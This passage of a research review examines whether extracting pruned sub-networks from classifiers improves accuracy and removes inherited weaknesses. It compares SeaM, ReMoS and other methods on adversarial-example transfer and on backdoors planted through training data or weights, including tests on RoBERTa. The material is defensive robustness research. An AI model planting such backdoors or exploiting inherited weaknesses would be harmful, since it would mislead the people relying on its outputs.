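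Other comparisons suggest that specialization accounts for most of the gain. Qi and colleagues trained a new ResNet20 on each five-class problem without removing any weights, and these networks averaged 77.15% accuracy, 8.9 points above the original. *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar effect on ImageNet. A network trained on all 1,000 classes scored 74% on 52 of them, while one trained only on those 52 scored 87%.

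The gain also disappears when the original network is fine-tuned too. In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks and SeaM sub-networks with about half the weights removed on five new datasets, including birds, flowers and indoor scenes. With ResNet50, the whole network averaged 85% accuracy and the sub-network 84%. With the smaller ResNet18, the averages were 80% and 79%. Aggarwal and colleagues fine-tune the unpruned network on the chosen classes and treat its accuracy as an upper bound for CRISP's pruned versions. Developers can therefore expect extraction to preserve accuracy on a narrow task, but not to improve on a full network fine-tuned for the same task.

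### Retraining and activation-based modules

Instead of extracting a sub-network, a developer could train a new network on the target problem. Qi and colleagues compared the two approaches on the superclass problems, using the original's architecture and training settings for the new networks. SeaM's sub-networks were more accurate than the new networks on both CIFAR-100 (82.76% vs. 77.15%) and ImageNet (85.63% vs. 75.56%).

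The likely reason is that the original learned from 50,000 pictures across all 100 CIFAR-100 classes, while five classes provide only 2,500. The retrained networks may also have scored lower than they could have, because settings that suit a large dataset don't always suit a small one. Fine-tuning the whole original on the target classes would have been a stronger baseline than training from scratch.

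Broad training can also teach a network components that it would struggle to learn from the narrow task alone. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) showed this with a task in which a network must decide whether certain positions in a string of zeros and ones contain an odd or even number of ones. They trained 40 networks on four small versions of the task, with four positions each, together with a version that combined all 16 positions, and 27 networks learned the combined version. When they trained 40 networks on the combined version alone, none learned it within two billion examples. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and don't know how strong the effect is in realistic tasks.

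Qi and colleagues also compared SeaM with Pan and Rajan's method, which selects neurons by activity. Pan and Rajan's published ResNet20 modules were less accurate than their original networks, by 1.04 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.47 on CIFAR-100, whereas SeaM's sub-networks were more accurate than the networks they came from. But the two tools ran on different networks, because converting a network from one tool's software to the other's reduced its accuracy by 5% to 10%.

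The two sets of accuracy figures may not measure the same thing. The originals in the Pan and Rajan comparison scored 92.85% and 72.92%, which look like results on the full ten-class and 100-class tests. By the calculation above, a network that scores 72.92% on 100 classes should reach about 86% on balanced single-class problems. If the modules' scores also come from the harder test, where all the modules together must pick one class, part of SeaM's advantage comes from being scored on an easier test. SeaM probably does choose weights more accurately, since it measures their effect on the answer directly, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

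### Operations and running time

SeaM removed 89.89% of the weights on average but only 74.71% of the operations. A convolutional layer applies the same weight at many positions in an image, so removing one weight can save thousands of operations or very few, depending on the layer. According to Mittal and colleagues, the convolutional layers of the standard ImageNet version of VGG16 hold about 10% of the weights but account for 99% of the operations. The weights SeaM kept must be ones that the network uses more often than average.

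Running time fell by even less, 42.41%. Qi and colleagues measured it on batches of 16 pictures with DeepSparse, a program that skips multiplications by zero. They point out that some of the running time goes to steps that involve no weights, such as applying activation functions and rearranging data, and that pruning doesn't shorten these steps.

Their measurements suggest that the remaining operations also run more slowly. VGG16's sub-networks for CIFAR-100 perform 47% more operations than those for CIFAR-10 and take 46% more time, so time rises almost in proportion to work. If steps that use no weights took up much of the time, the difference would be smaller, because both sets of sub-networks have the same steps. Each remaining operation takes more than twice as long as an operation in the original VGG16. Scattered weights could explain this, because the processor has to look up where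 each one is instead of reading them in order. Aggarwal and colleagues cite evidence that, because of irregular memory access, scattered zeros don't noticeably speed up a network until about 99% of its weights are gone.

The smallest time saving, 12.87%, was for VGG16 on CIFAR-100, where the sub-networks keep more of the original's operations than any others in the table. Measurement error probably also made the saving look slightly smaller. The two VGG16 originals perform almost the same number of operations, but Qi and colleagues timed one at 6.82 milliseconds per batch and the other at 6.37. With the slower time as the baseline, the saving would be about 19%. They warn in their code's documentation that other programs running on the same processors make the timings fluctuate.

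### Methods that retrain the remaining weights

Most other evidence comes from methods that fine-tune the network after pruning, and fine-tuning makes the choice of weights much less important. Mittal and colleagues removed filters from a 1,000-class network and fine-tuned it on 52 classes. They compared several ways of choosing which filters to keep, including choosing at random, keeping those with the largest weights, and a class-specific method that used gradients calculated on pictures of the 52 classes.

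| How they chose the filters | 75% of filters kept | 50% kept | 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 85.9% | 82.0% | 69.2% |
| Largest weights | 86.7% | 82.3% | 72.9% |
| Largest gradients on the 52 classes | 85.7% | 79.5% | 65.5% |

Removing filters at random worked better than the class-specific method at every level. Even with half its filters removed at random, the network scored eight points higher on the 52 classes than the 1,000-class original. A sub-network can therefore outperform its original even if the weights to remove were chosen without regard to their importance.

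SeaM can't repair accuracy this way, because it leaves the kept weights unchanged. In another experiment, on all 1,000 classes, Mittal and colleagues pruned the convolutional layers and then retrained only the fully connected layers at the end of the network. Accuracy was 8%, compared with 67% when they retrained everything. Retraining the final layers evidently can't make up for a poor choice of filters. SeaM's mask may not be the reason its accuracy rises, but the mask must be well chosen for SeaM to remain accurate with only 10% of the weights.

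Later work has found a small benefit from careful selection even with fine-tuning. CATRO keeps the combinations of channels that give similar values for pictures of the same class and different values for pictures of different classes. Hu and colleagues used it to cut the number of operations by about 84% on 5, 10 and 20 classes of CIFAR-100. Accuracy rose by 0.4 points for ResNet-32 on five classes and fell by 0.2 to 2.3 points in the other five cases. The losses were larger with 20 classes than with five.

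They also pruned a classifier that recognizes 43 traffic signs, for use in a driver-assistance system that might need only some of them. With about 91% fewer operations, it correctly recognized 99.4% of speed-limit signs and 99.0% of direction signs. With about 98% fewer, the figures were 97.0% and 98.6%.

As a check, Hu and colleagues selected channels for speed-limit signs and then fine-tuned the network on direction signs. Accuracy was 98.53%, against 99.04% with channels selected for direction signs. The reverse swap lowered accuracy from 99.39% to 99.08%. In both cases, the network made roughly 50% more mistakes with channels selected for the other task.

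CRISP removes a larger share of the weights. On ten ImageNet classes, Aggarwal and colleagues kept accuracy at about 85% with more than 92% of the weights removed, whereas removing only whole blocks of weights began to fail at around 80% removal. With VGG16 on ten ImageNet classes, CRISP kept accuracy above 95% using 44% of the original network's operations. OCAP, an earlier class-specific method, reached about 80% accuracy using 73% of the operations. Aggarwal and colleagues also report that layers ran up to 14 times as fast as in the unpruned network, but they simulated this on a chip they designed for CRISP's regular patterns of zeros.

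Michaud and colleagues asked whether pruning is a better way to obtain a small specialist network than distillation, which trains a new network to imitate a larger one's outputs. They took a network that recognizes handwritten digits, made specialists for the even digits, and required each to reach 97% accuracy. Pruning produced smaller networks from less data than either distillation or training from scratch. Of the three methods, only pruning could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

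Pruning also did better than distillation when Michaud and colleagues made a specialist in Python code from Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They present the advantage as tentative because they hadn't tuned the training settings for each model. Removing neurons badly damaged the model's predictions, but a little further training on Python repaired most of the damage. With enough further training, choosing the neurons at random worked about as well as ranking them, as in the much older ImageNet results.

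They suspect that random choice works because a skill is usually spread over much of the network, not confined to a set of "Python neurons". Their results on an artificial task support this. They trained networks on two unrelated groups of problems, then removed as many neurons as they could without permanently losing the ability to solve one group. In many cases, a little training also restored some performance on the other group, although in some networks the two separated cleanly. An extra round of training that penalized the weights of whole neurons made the separation much more reliable. In an ordinary network, the weights that a search keeps may therefore still hold a good deal of what the original learned for other tasks.

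### The missing curve

The retention rates in SeaM's results depend partly on α, the factor that sets how heavily the search penalizes keeping weights. With α at 1, halving the retention rate from 10% to 5% lowers the penalty by 0.05. This improves the overall objective only if the probability the network typically assigns to the correct class falls no further than from about 95% to 90%. With α at 2, that probability could fall to about 86%. Where the search keeps 10% of the weights, the same task might therefore work with fewer.

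The rows of SeaM's table don't all use the same value of α, which sets the trade-off. The documentation lists defaults of 1 for the CIFAR-10 networks, 1.5 for the CIFAR-100 single-class problems and 2 for the superclass problems. Individual searches could use other values, and one of the saved superclass results used 1. Some of the differences in retention between rows may come from α and not from the difficulty of the tasks. If Qi and colleagues chose α by comparing accuracy on the test images, the reported gains are also slightly too high.

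Running the search at many values of α would produce a curve of accuracy against retention for a single target problem. The closest plot Qi and colleagues have published is for ResNet18. They stopped the search after removing 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 70% of the weights and then fine-tuned the remaining weights, and accuracy was stable overall. Aggarwal and colleagues plot accuracy at much lower retention rates, but they also fine-tune. Michaud and colleagues removed neurons from a language model without further training, and the loss rose quickly even when they removed few. However, they ranked the neurons one at a time instead of searching for a mask that works as a whole.

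None of these curves shows how accuracy changes in a classifier with unchanged weights, from keeping every weight to keeping so few that a mask search can no longer find a working sub-network. The first point on such a curve, with every weight kept and only the head trained, would also provide the missing test of why accuracy rises.

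## The view that removing weights removes vulnerabilities

People who expect a sub-network to be safer than the original network rely on two arguments. The inheritance argument is that some of the original's weaknesses lie in weights the target problem doesn't need, so deleting those weights also removes the weaknesses. The sensitivity argument is that a network with fewer weights has fewer ways to amplify a small change in its input. This should hold for almost any choice of weights, while the inheritance argument requires a developer to find the right ones to remove.

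### The inheritance argument

*ReMoS* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) compares a downloaded network to a software library. A function in the library might contain a division that fails when one of its inputs is zero. An application that copies the whole function also copies the bug, and an attacker who reads the public code can work out how to trigger it. If the application doesn't need that part of the function, its developer can avoid the bug by copying only the lines it does need.

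Zhang and colleagues argue that fine-tuned networks inherit the original's faults because fine-tuning on a small dataset leaves the weights behind those faults almost untouched. When they compared weights before and after ordinary fine-tuning, most had hardly changed. An attacker therefore needs only full access to the public original and a general idea of what the fine-tuned model is for.

Later work supports the claim that faults carry over. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports more than 20,000 tests of attacks transferred to models fine-tuned from public networks. Attacks made with only the public weights were nearly as strong as those made with full access to the fine-tuned model. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) compares the internal signals of networks before and after fine-tuning. The signals were more alike for adversarial images than for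 ordinary ones, especially when the developer had trained only a small number of weights.

This doesn't show which weights carry the faults. Fine-tuning also barely changes most of the weights that the target problem uses, so the faults could equally well pass through those. To find out, researchers have to remove the weights that the problem doesn't use and see whether the faults disappear.

### How ReMoS selects weights

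Zhang and colleagues built ReMoS for this purpose. It first runs the target problem's training data through the original model and counts how often each neuron's output exceeds a threshold. A weight's coverage is the sum of the counts for the two neurons it connects.

The tool then ranks all the weights twice, from lowest to highest coverage and from smallest to largest size, and subtracts the size rank from the coverage rank. In a network of 1,000 weights, a small weight between two often active neurons might rank 900th for coverage and 300th for size, giving it a score of 600. A large weight between less active neurons might rank 400th for coverage and 950th for size, giving it a score of −550. ReMoS keeps the weights that score above a cut-off and sets the others to zero. The developer then fine-tunes the whole network, so the zeroed weights learn new values from the target data alone.

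Penalizing large weights is the opposite of ordinary pruning, which usually removes the smallest weights first. Zhang and colleagues treat a weight's size as a sign of how much of the original model's knowledge it holds, and want to copy only as much of that knowledge as the new task requires. The large weights that ReMoS removes are mostly in the later layers, which respond to more specialized features.

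The removed weights can become non-zero again in later training, so the finished model may have as many non-zero weights as the original and is not a sub-network in the strict sense.

### Seven inherited defects

Zhang and colleagues tested ReMoS on four networks, two for images and two for text, with eight datasets and seven kinds of defect. Four of the defects are weaknesses to adversarial examples. The other three are backdoors, hidden responses that an attacker trains into a network. For example, the attacker might add a Firefox logo to some training pictures and label them wrongly, so that the network later misclassifies pictures with the logo.

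They measured success with the defect inheritance rate, which here is the share of malicious inputs made using the original model that also fool the derived model. A low rate means that most attacks prepared on the original no longer work, but it doesn't measure whether new attacks would.

| Defect | Type of data | Rate after ordinary fine-tuning | Relative reduction with ReMoS |
|---|---|---|---|
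| Adversarial, aimed at the layer before the output | Images | 58.0% | 75% (ResNet18), 78% (ResNet50) |
| Adversarial, aimed at neurons throughout the network | Images | 52.6% | 63% |
| Backdoor planted through training data | Images | 72.9% | 86% |
| Adversarial, greedy word swaps | Text | 64.9% | 40% (average for both text attacks) |
| Adversarial, swaps of the most important words | Text | 94.7% | 40% (average for both text attacks) |
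| Backdoor planted through training data | Text | 96.7% | 50% |
| Backdoor planted through the weights | Text | 97.9% | 61% |

The reductions therefore range from 63% to 86% for images and from 40% to 61% for text. Accuracy fell by less than 2% for images and less than 3% for text. In discussing their results, Zhang and colleagues give a higher average, 75.5%, for the first rate in the table.

Results varied widely between individual tests, which the averages don't show. In one test with RoBERTa, a language model, ReMoS reduced the backdoor inheritance rate from 93.9% to 18.1%. In another, with the same model and attack method but different data, the rate fell only from 96.5% to 85.9%.

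Zhang and colleagues also tried ordinary pruning, removing the smallest 80% of the weights after fine-tuning. For the image attacks aimed at the layer before the output, the inheritance rate was 1.06 times the rate without pruning. Removing many weights is evidently not enough to stop attacks from transferring. This fits the inheritance argument, which depends on which weights are removed, but it also shows that most of the weights in these networks had little to do with the weaknesses.

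Training a new network from scratch gave the lowest inheritance rates, and ReMoS often came close. But the networks trained from scratch were on average only 58% as accurate as the fine-tuned ones, because the target datasets were too small to train them well.

### SeaM's test

Qi and colleagues repeated the image test in the fine-tuning experiment described in the previous section, which used ResNet18, ResNet50 and five new datasets. They compared fine-tuning the whole network with applying ReMoS or SeaM before fine-tuning. The table gives the averages across the five datasets.

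| Method | Weights removed | ResNet18 accuracy | ResNet18 inheritance rate | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 inheritance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | None | 80% | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| ReMoS | 10% (ResNet18), 3% (ResNet50) | 74% | 40% | 82% | 19% |
| SeaM | About 50% | 79% | 19% | 84% | 14% |

Across both networks, the average rate fell from 73% with fine-tuning alone to 16% with SeaM. This is a drop of 57 percentage points, or a relative reduction of about 78%, though Qi and colleagues describe it as 57% fewer inherited defects.

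With ResNet50, SeaM's models misclassified 16% of ordinary pictures but only 14% of the malicious ones. An attack shouldn't make a model more accurate, so the malicious set probably excluded pictures that the model already got wrong.

Qi and colleagues think SeaM did better than ReMoS because it removed more weights. The ResNet50 results suggest that the number of weights removed matters less than that. ReMoS removed only 3% of the weights and lowered the rate by 47 points, while SeaM removed about half and lowered it by 52. Either the faults were concentrated in a few weights, or removing a few large weights made fine-tuning produce a network different enough that the old attacks no longer worked.

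Another of their results supports the second explanation. ReMoS's developers had added Dropout layers, which switch off random neurons during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. When Qi and colleagues added these layers to ResNet18, the inheritance rate fell from 79% to 44% for ordinary fine-tuning, from 19% to 12% for SeaM, and from 40% to 20% for ReMoS. SeaM still had the lowest rate, but its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning shrank from 60 percentage points to 32. Changing how a model is fine-tuned can therefore stop many inherited attacks without removing any of the original's weights.

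A useful check would be to remove a random half of the weights and then fine-tune. If the inheritance rate fell as far as it did with SeaM, the cause would be the disruption to the network, not the removal of irrelevant weights. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues report this test. Removing the smallest weights is a poor substitute because it disturbs a network much less than removing weights at random.

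The test also doesn't cover SeaM's most distinctive sub-networks, which keep about 10% of the weights and leave them unchanged. Qi and colleagues considered the small networks and datasets from the experiments on those sub-networks unsuitable for testing fine-tuning. The original networks they used were ordinary ImageNet networks without adversarial training, so the results can show that weaknesses disappear but not that resistance to attack survives.

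### Sparsity and sensitivity

The sensitivity argument doesn't depend on finding faulty weights. A network's sensitivity is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it, which mathematicians call the Lipschitz constant. Guo, Zhang and colleagues, in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, published in 2018, use it to calculate a safety margin:

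safety margin = lead of the winning class ÷ sensitivity of that lead

A change to the input smaller than the margin cannot alter the network's answer. If there are several rival classes, the margin is the smallest of the values calculated for each one.

The toy layer from the first section gave "fire" a score of 9 and "cat" a 3, a lead of 6. Suppose an attacker can change each feature by the same small amount. A feature's effect on the lead depends on the difference between its two weights, which is 1 for orange, −5 for whiskers and 5 for smoke. The sizes of these differences add up to a sensitivity of 11, so the margin is 6/11, or 0.55. The next table shows what happens if a developer sets one of the six weights to zero.

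| Weight removed | Lead of "fire" | Sensitivity | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 11 | 0.55 |
| Fire's weight on whiskers (−1) | 8 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Cat's weight on smoke (−2) | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Cat's weight on orange (1) | 7 | 12 | 0.58 |

Removing fire's weight on whiskers lowers the sensitivity and increases the margin, as the argument predicts. Removing cat's weight on smoke lowers the sensitivity even further, but it also reduces the lead to zero, so the slightest change can change the answer. In the last row, the sensitivity rises because the removed weight had been cancelling part of fire's response to orange. The margin still grows slightly because the lead rises by more.

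Guo and colleagues prove that if each weight in a deep network has a fixed chance of being zero, independently of the others, an upper limit on the network's average sensitivity falls as that chance rises. SeaM's masks are not random in this way, and the proof doesn't cover what happens to the lead.

They also tested the idea on networks that classify handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. They repeatedly removed the smallest weights, retrained the network, and ran new attacks on each version. Robustness rose at first, then fell once the networks became too sparse. In some cases, it began to fall before accuracy on ordinary images did, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would have missed the decline.

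Guo and colleagues trained a small network to classify digits, with a penalty on the size of its weights that also made more of its neurons inactive. As the share of inactive neurons feeding the last layer rose from 45% to 76%, accuracy under a one-step attack rose from 28.6% to 39.9%. When the share reached 95%, accuracy under attack fell to 21.0%. Accuracy on clean images stayed close to 98% throughout.

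With extreme pruning, whether a network becomes more or less robust can depend on the attack. One digit network with 98.2% of its weights removed scored 38.2% under the one-step attack, compared with 26.6% for its full version. But it was less robust against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that will fool a network. DeepFool needed an average change of 1.11 units to fool the pruned network and 1.39 to fool the full version. A second network, with 99.1% of its weights removed, did worse than its full version on both tests.

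Guo and colleagues found a benefit from moderate sparsity under all four of their attacks, but these didn't include PGD, and two took only a single gradient step. They also retrained the networks between rounds of pruning, which may explain part of the benefit. They mention that two other groups testing pruned networks at about the same time reached opposite conclusions.

A more recent experiment supports the same idea for the features a classifier uses. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarizes a picture in a short list of numbers, each a weighted sum of all the pixels, and a sparse version uses fewer pixels for each number. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) reports that, on a two-class version of CIFAR, classifiers using sparse features stayed accurate under stronger fresh attacks than classifiers using ordinary PCA did. The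 advantage was slight against an attack that used only the classifier's scores. Sparse features give an attacker fewer pixels through which to influence each number, which is similar to the mechanism proposed for pruning, although the experiment didn't prune a trained network.

### A guarantee for pruned controllers

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no attack within the budget can do more than a stated amount of damage. *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (2023) reports that pruning generally improves such guarantees for classifiers. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* proves that pruning can never worsen one particular guarantee in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards.

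In this setting, the attacker slightly changes what the controller observes, but not the world itself. The theorem applies to ordinary layered networks that choose either from a list of actions or from a bell curve of fixed width around a preferred action. The researchers show that

largest loss of reward ≤ C × S × ε

where ε is the attacker's budget, C depends on the task and the type of controller, and S is an upper limit on the network's sensitivity. To calculate S, they take the weights of each layer as a matrix and work out two quantities. One is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The other is the square root of the largest column sum times the largest row sum, ignoring minus signs. They take the smaller of the two for each layer and multiply the results together, along with a factor for each layer's activation function.

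Pruning can't increase S, because setting a weight to zero can't increase the sum of squares or the sum of absolute values in any layer. The theorem holds however the pruned weights are chosen, as long as the other weights stay the same.

The argument is weak because S is only an upper limit on a layer's sensitivity. When input and output changes are measured by their ordinary length, the layer's actual sensitivity is its spectral norm, the most that the matrix can stretch any input. The spectral norm can rise while S falls, as happens when the last entry of the matrix [[1, 1], [1, −1]] is set to zero.

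| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm (actual sensitivity) | 1.414 | 1.618 |
| Largest row sum | 2 | 2 |
| Square root of largest column sum × largest row sum | 2 | 2 |
| Frobenius norm | 2 | 1.732 |
| The theorem's value (smaller of the last two) | 2 | 1.732 |

Pruning lowers the theorem's value by 13% but raises the actual sensitivity by 14%. The removed weight helped cancel changes. In the original matrix, the second output subtracts one input from the other, so an attacker who adds 1 to both inputs changes the outputs by 2 and 0. After pruning, the same attack changes them by 2 and 1.

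The largest row sum stays the same because the first row still adds up to 2. Pruning can't increase this sum, which is the right measure of a single layer's sensitivity if the attacker can change every input by up to ε and only the largest change in any one output matters. But a classifier's answer depends on the difference between two outputs, and the toy layer's last row showed that removing a weight can make this difference more sensitive. In a network with several layers, multiplying the layers' largest row sums again gives only an upper limit on sensitivity.

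A lower upper limit therefore doesn't necessarily mean a larger safety margin. The network may become more sensitive while staying below the limit, or its sensitivity may fall more slowly than its lead. The researchers acknowledge that their limit can be loose, and that a tighter one, based on how the network responds near a particular input, doesn't always fall with pruning. For networks that can be compressed by whole neurons or channels, another bound supports the opposite conclusion, as the section on new weaknesses explains.

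The settings in their experiments show how loose the limit can be. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the budget is 0.075 and the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards, is 0.99. With these values, the formula limits the loss to about 5,900 × S times the largest reward for a single step. But discounting already limits any loss to 200 times that reward. The guarantee therefore adds information only if S is below about 0.03, and a controller with such a low S would hardly react to what it observes. Pruning lowers S in a realistic controller, but not enough to make the guarantee informative.

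### Results on control tasks

The experiments in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* are better evidence than the guarantee. The researchers pruned controllers for three simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah), using four methods of choosing which weights to remove. For each robot and method, they picked the pruning level with the best combined performance with and without attacks. In 11 of the 12 cases, the pruned controller's average performance under attack was 13% to 37% better than the unpruned controller's. The unpruned controllers had already been trained against perturbed observations, so pruning added to an existing defence.

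These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the pruning levels after seeing the results. The benefit was also unreliable. They trained each controller five times from different random starting points, and in 7 of the 12 cases, the worst of the five performed worse under attack than the unpruned baseline. For Walker2d, one method's worst result was 22% of the baseline. Some curves also collapsed at high pruning levels, much as Guo and colleagues had found with classifiers.

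Removing weights at random gave the highest average performance under attack for all three robots, although the researchers found it less dependable than removing the smallest weights. The sensitivity argument can explain this, since it doesn't depend on finding particular weights. But the controllers continued training while the researchers pruned them, so their other weights changed too. The theorem doesn't cover those changes, and neither it nor the experiments involve cutting a network down to a narrower task.

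### Removing weights that disagree

The latest evidence for the view comes from *Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026), which describes a way to choose which weights to remove without looking for adversarial weaknesses. The method is meant to produce classifiers that work on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. It calculates each weight's gradient separately for several kinds of training picture, such as photographs and sketches. If the gradients would move the weight in the same direction, the weight probably helps to recognize something common to all those kinds of picture. If training on photographs would increase the weight and training on sketches would reduce it, the method is more likely to remove it.

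Sazdar and colleagues' networks kept more than 98% of the original's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of pictures with 80% of the weights removed, and were more accurate than the original with 40% removed. They also report greater robustness to adversarial perturbations, although their method doesn't use attacked pictures to choose weights. The method needs no fine-tuning after pruning, so the result is more relevant than most of the other evidence to SeaM, which leaves the weights it keeps unchanged. But their networks still recognize all the original classes. They remove weights that work inconsistently across kinds of pictures, whereas extraction also removes weights that work well for classes the developer doesn't need.

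## The view that vulnerabilities stay in the weights the task needs

A mask search keeps the weights that help predict the right class on ordinary pictures. Some of the patterns that predict a class are also easy for an attacker to disturb, and a search guided by accuracy does not penalize the weights that detect them. If this is right, the weights that make a sub-network accurate also make it vulnerable, so extraction preserves the source of many adversarial examples.

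### Fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, developed the theory behind this view. They define a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry something looks. In a problem with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if its value tends to agree with the label:

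average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the most harmful change δ that the budget allows:

average of [ the minimum, over allowed changes δ, of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A fragile feature, which Ilyas and colleagues call "non-robust", helps predict the label on ordinary inputs but not on inputs with small adversarial changes. Ordinary training treats robust and non-robust features alike, because its loss depends only on how well they predict the label.

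The same is true of SeaM's objective. Suppose a network uses two features to tell wolves from bears (the numbers here are invented). The animal's outline adds 1 to the correct class's lead, and an attacker can reduce this by 0.2. A faint texture adds 2, but an attacker can reduce this by 5.

| Features kept | Lead on an ordinary picture | Cross-entropy | Lead under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline and texture | 3 | 0.05 | −2.2 |
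| Outline only | 1 | 0.31 | 0.8 |

Removing the weights that detect the texture would correct the network's answer under attack but raise the cross-entropy by 0.26. If this image were typical and α were 1, removing them would lower SeaM's loss only if they made up more than 26% of the network.

### Training on relabelled pictures

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real datasets contain fragile features that are useful on their own. For each training picture, they chose another class at random, changed the picture slightly so that an ordinarily trained network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", for example. To a person, the new set looks like ordinary pictures with the wrong labels.

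A new network was trained on pictures that had been altered to fool an earlier network and given incorrect labels. It scored 63.3% on unmodified CIFAR-10 pictures with the correct labels, where guessing gives 10%. If the adversarial changes were only quirks of the earlier network, the new one would have learned nothing that helped it classify unmodified pictures.

The changes might also add a little of what people recognize as a cat, so in a second version Ilyas and colleagues chose the new label by a fixed rule. For example, every dog might become a cat and every cat a truck. A network that learned the visible shapes would then call ordinary dogs cats and do worse than guessing, but the new network scored 43.7%.

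| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The theory also explains why attacks transfer. Networks trained on similar pictures tend to learn the same fragile features, so a change that disturbs these features in one network disturbs them in others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures relabelled by a fixed rule. Adversarial examples from the first network transferred most often to the designs that had learned most from these pictures. A sub-network has more in common with its original than a separately trained network does, so attacks should transfer to it at least as easily.

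### Evidence since 2019

An accuracy-guided search is more likely to keep fragile features if accuracy depends heavily on them. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random relabelling on five sets of medical images. On one set of tissue images, a network that had learned only fragile features scored 59.2%, compared with 11% for guessing. An ordinary network scored 88.6%, and one with adversarial training, which discourages reliance on fragile features, scored 76.1%. Across the five sets, adversarial training lowered accuracy by between 2 and 12 points. A mask search that dropped fragile features might lose a similar amount.

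Theoretical work also suggests that ordinary networks depend on fragile features. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) studied a two-layer network and artificial data with sparse robust features and dense fragile ones. They prove that ordinary training mainly learns the fragile features, while adversarial training suppresses them and strengthens the robust ones.

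Fragile features can also mislead a network when nobody is attacking it. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The adversarially trained network alone was right on 4.3% of them, and removing fine detail from those pictures corrected the ordinary network's answer in almost a third of cases. A mask search might drop some fragile features because they cause such errors. But the ordinary network alone was right on 10.0% of the pictures, which suggests that fragile features help more often than they hurt.

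In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question whether these features are real properties of the pictures. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures that contained only robust or only fragile features, using self-supervised methods, which learn from pictures without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches. They then added a simple classifier on top. In the worst of four training methods, networks trained on robust features kept 79% of the accuracy they would have had with ordinary pictures, while those trained on fragile features kept 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts that work mainly in supervised learning, where every training picture has a label.

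This matters more for the general theory than for extraction, because SeaM searches with labelled images and the usual supervised loss. It will therefore keep a shortcut that works in supervised learning, whether or not the shortcut is useful outside it.

A more serious difficulty is that some adversarial examples don't use fragile features at all. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the relabelling experiment, with accuracies of 62.0% for random labels and 33.4% for the fixed rule. They then used Preetum Nakkiran's 2019 method for making adversarial examples that fool one network but not others of the same design. Networks trained on these examples scored 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing. The changes in these examples evidently exploited something peculiar to the attacked network's weights.

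To measure how common such "bugs" are, Crawford and colleagues attacked one network and checked how much the resulting examples changed the outputs of four others with the same design but different random starting weights. They counted an example as a bug if this change was less than a tenth of the typical difference in output between ordinary pictures of the two classes.

| Attacked network (CIFAR-10) | Budget | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks that were bugs |
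|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

The share of bugs depends on the cut-off, and the 36.6% falls to 9.0% when the cut-off is ten times stricter. Even so, the figures suggest that the view is better supported for some original networks than for others. At the usual budget of 8/255, nearly every successful attack on the ordinary network disturbed features that the other networks had also learned, so a mask is unlikely to remove these weaknesses while keeping the network accurate. In the adversarially trained network, a larger share of the remaining weaknesses depended on its particular weights, so removing weights might eliminate some of these weaknesses or replace them with others.

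Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, instead attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by making each feature a pattern across many neurons. These patterns overlap, so each feature slightly affects the others. The interference is small on ordinary pictures because few features are active at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many features so that their effects add up. Gorton and Lewis think the relabelling experiment worked because adversarial changes contain overlapping combinations of features that are useful in themselves.

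They tested this on small artificial networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. More superposition made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, they could test only how adversarial training affected superposition, which they had to measure indirectly.

If superposition is a main cause of vulnerability, extraction could increase or reduce it. A sub-network for five classes may represent fewer features, which would reduce the overlap between them, but it also has far fewer weights to keep them separate.

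### Attacks transferred to pruned networks

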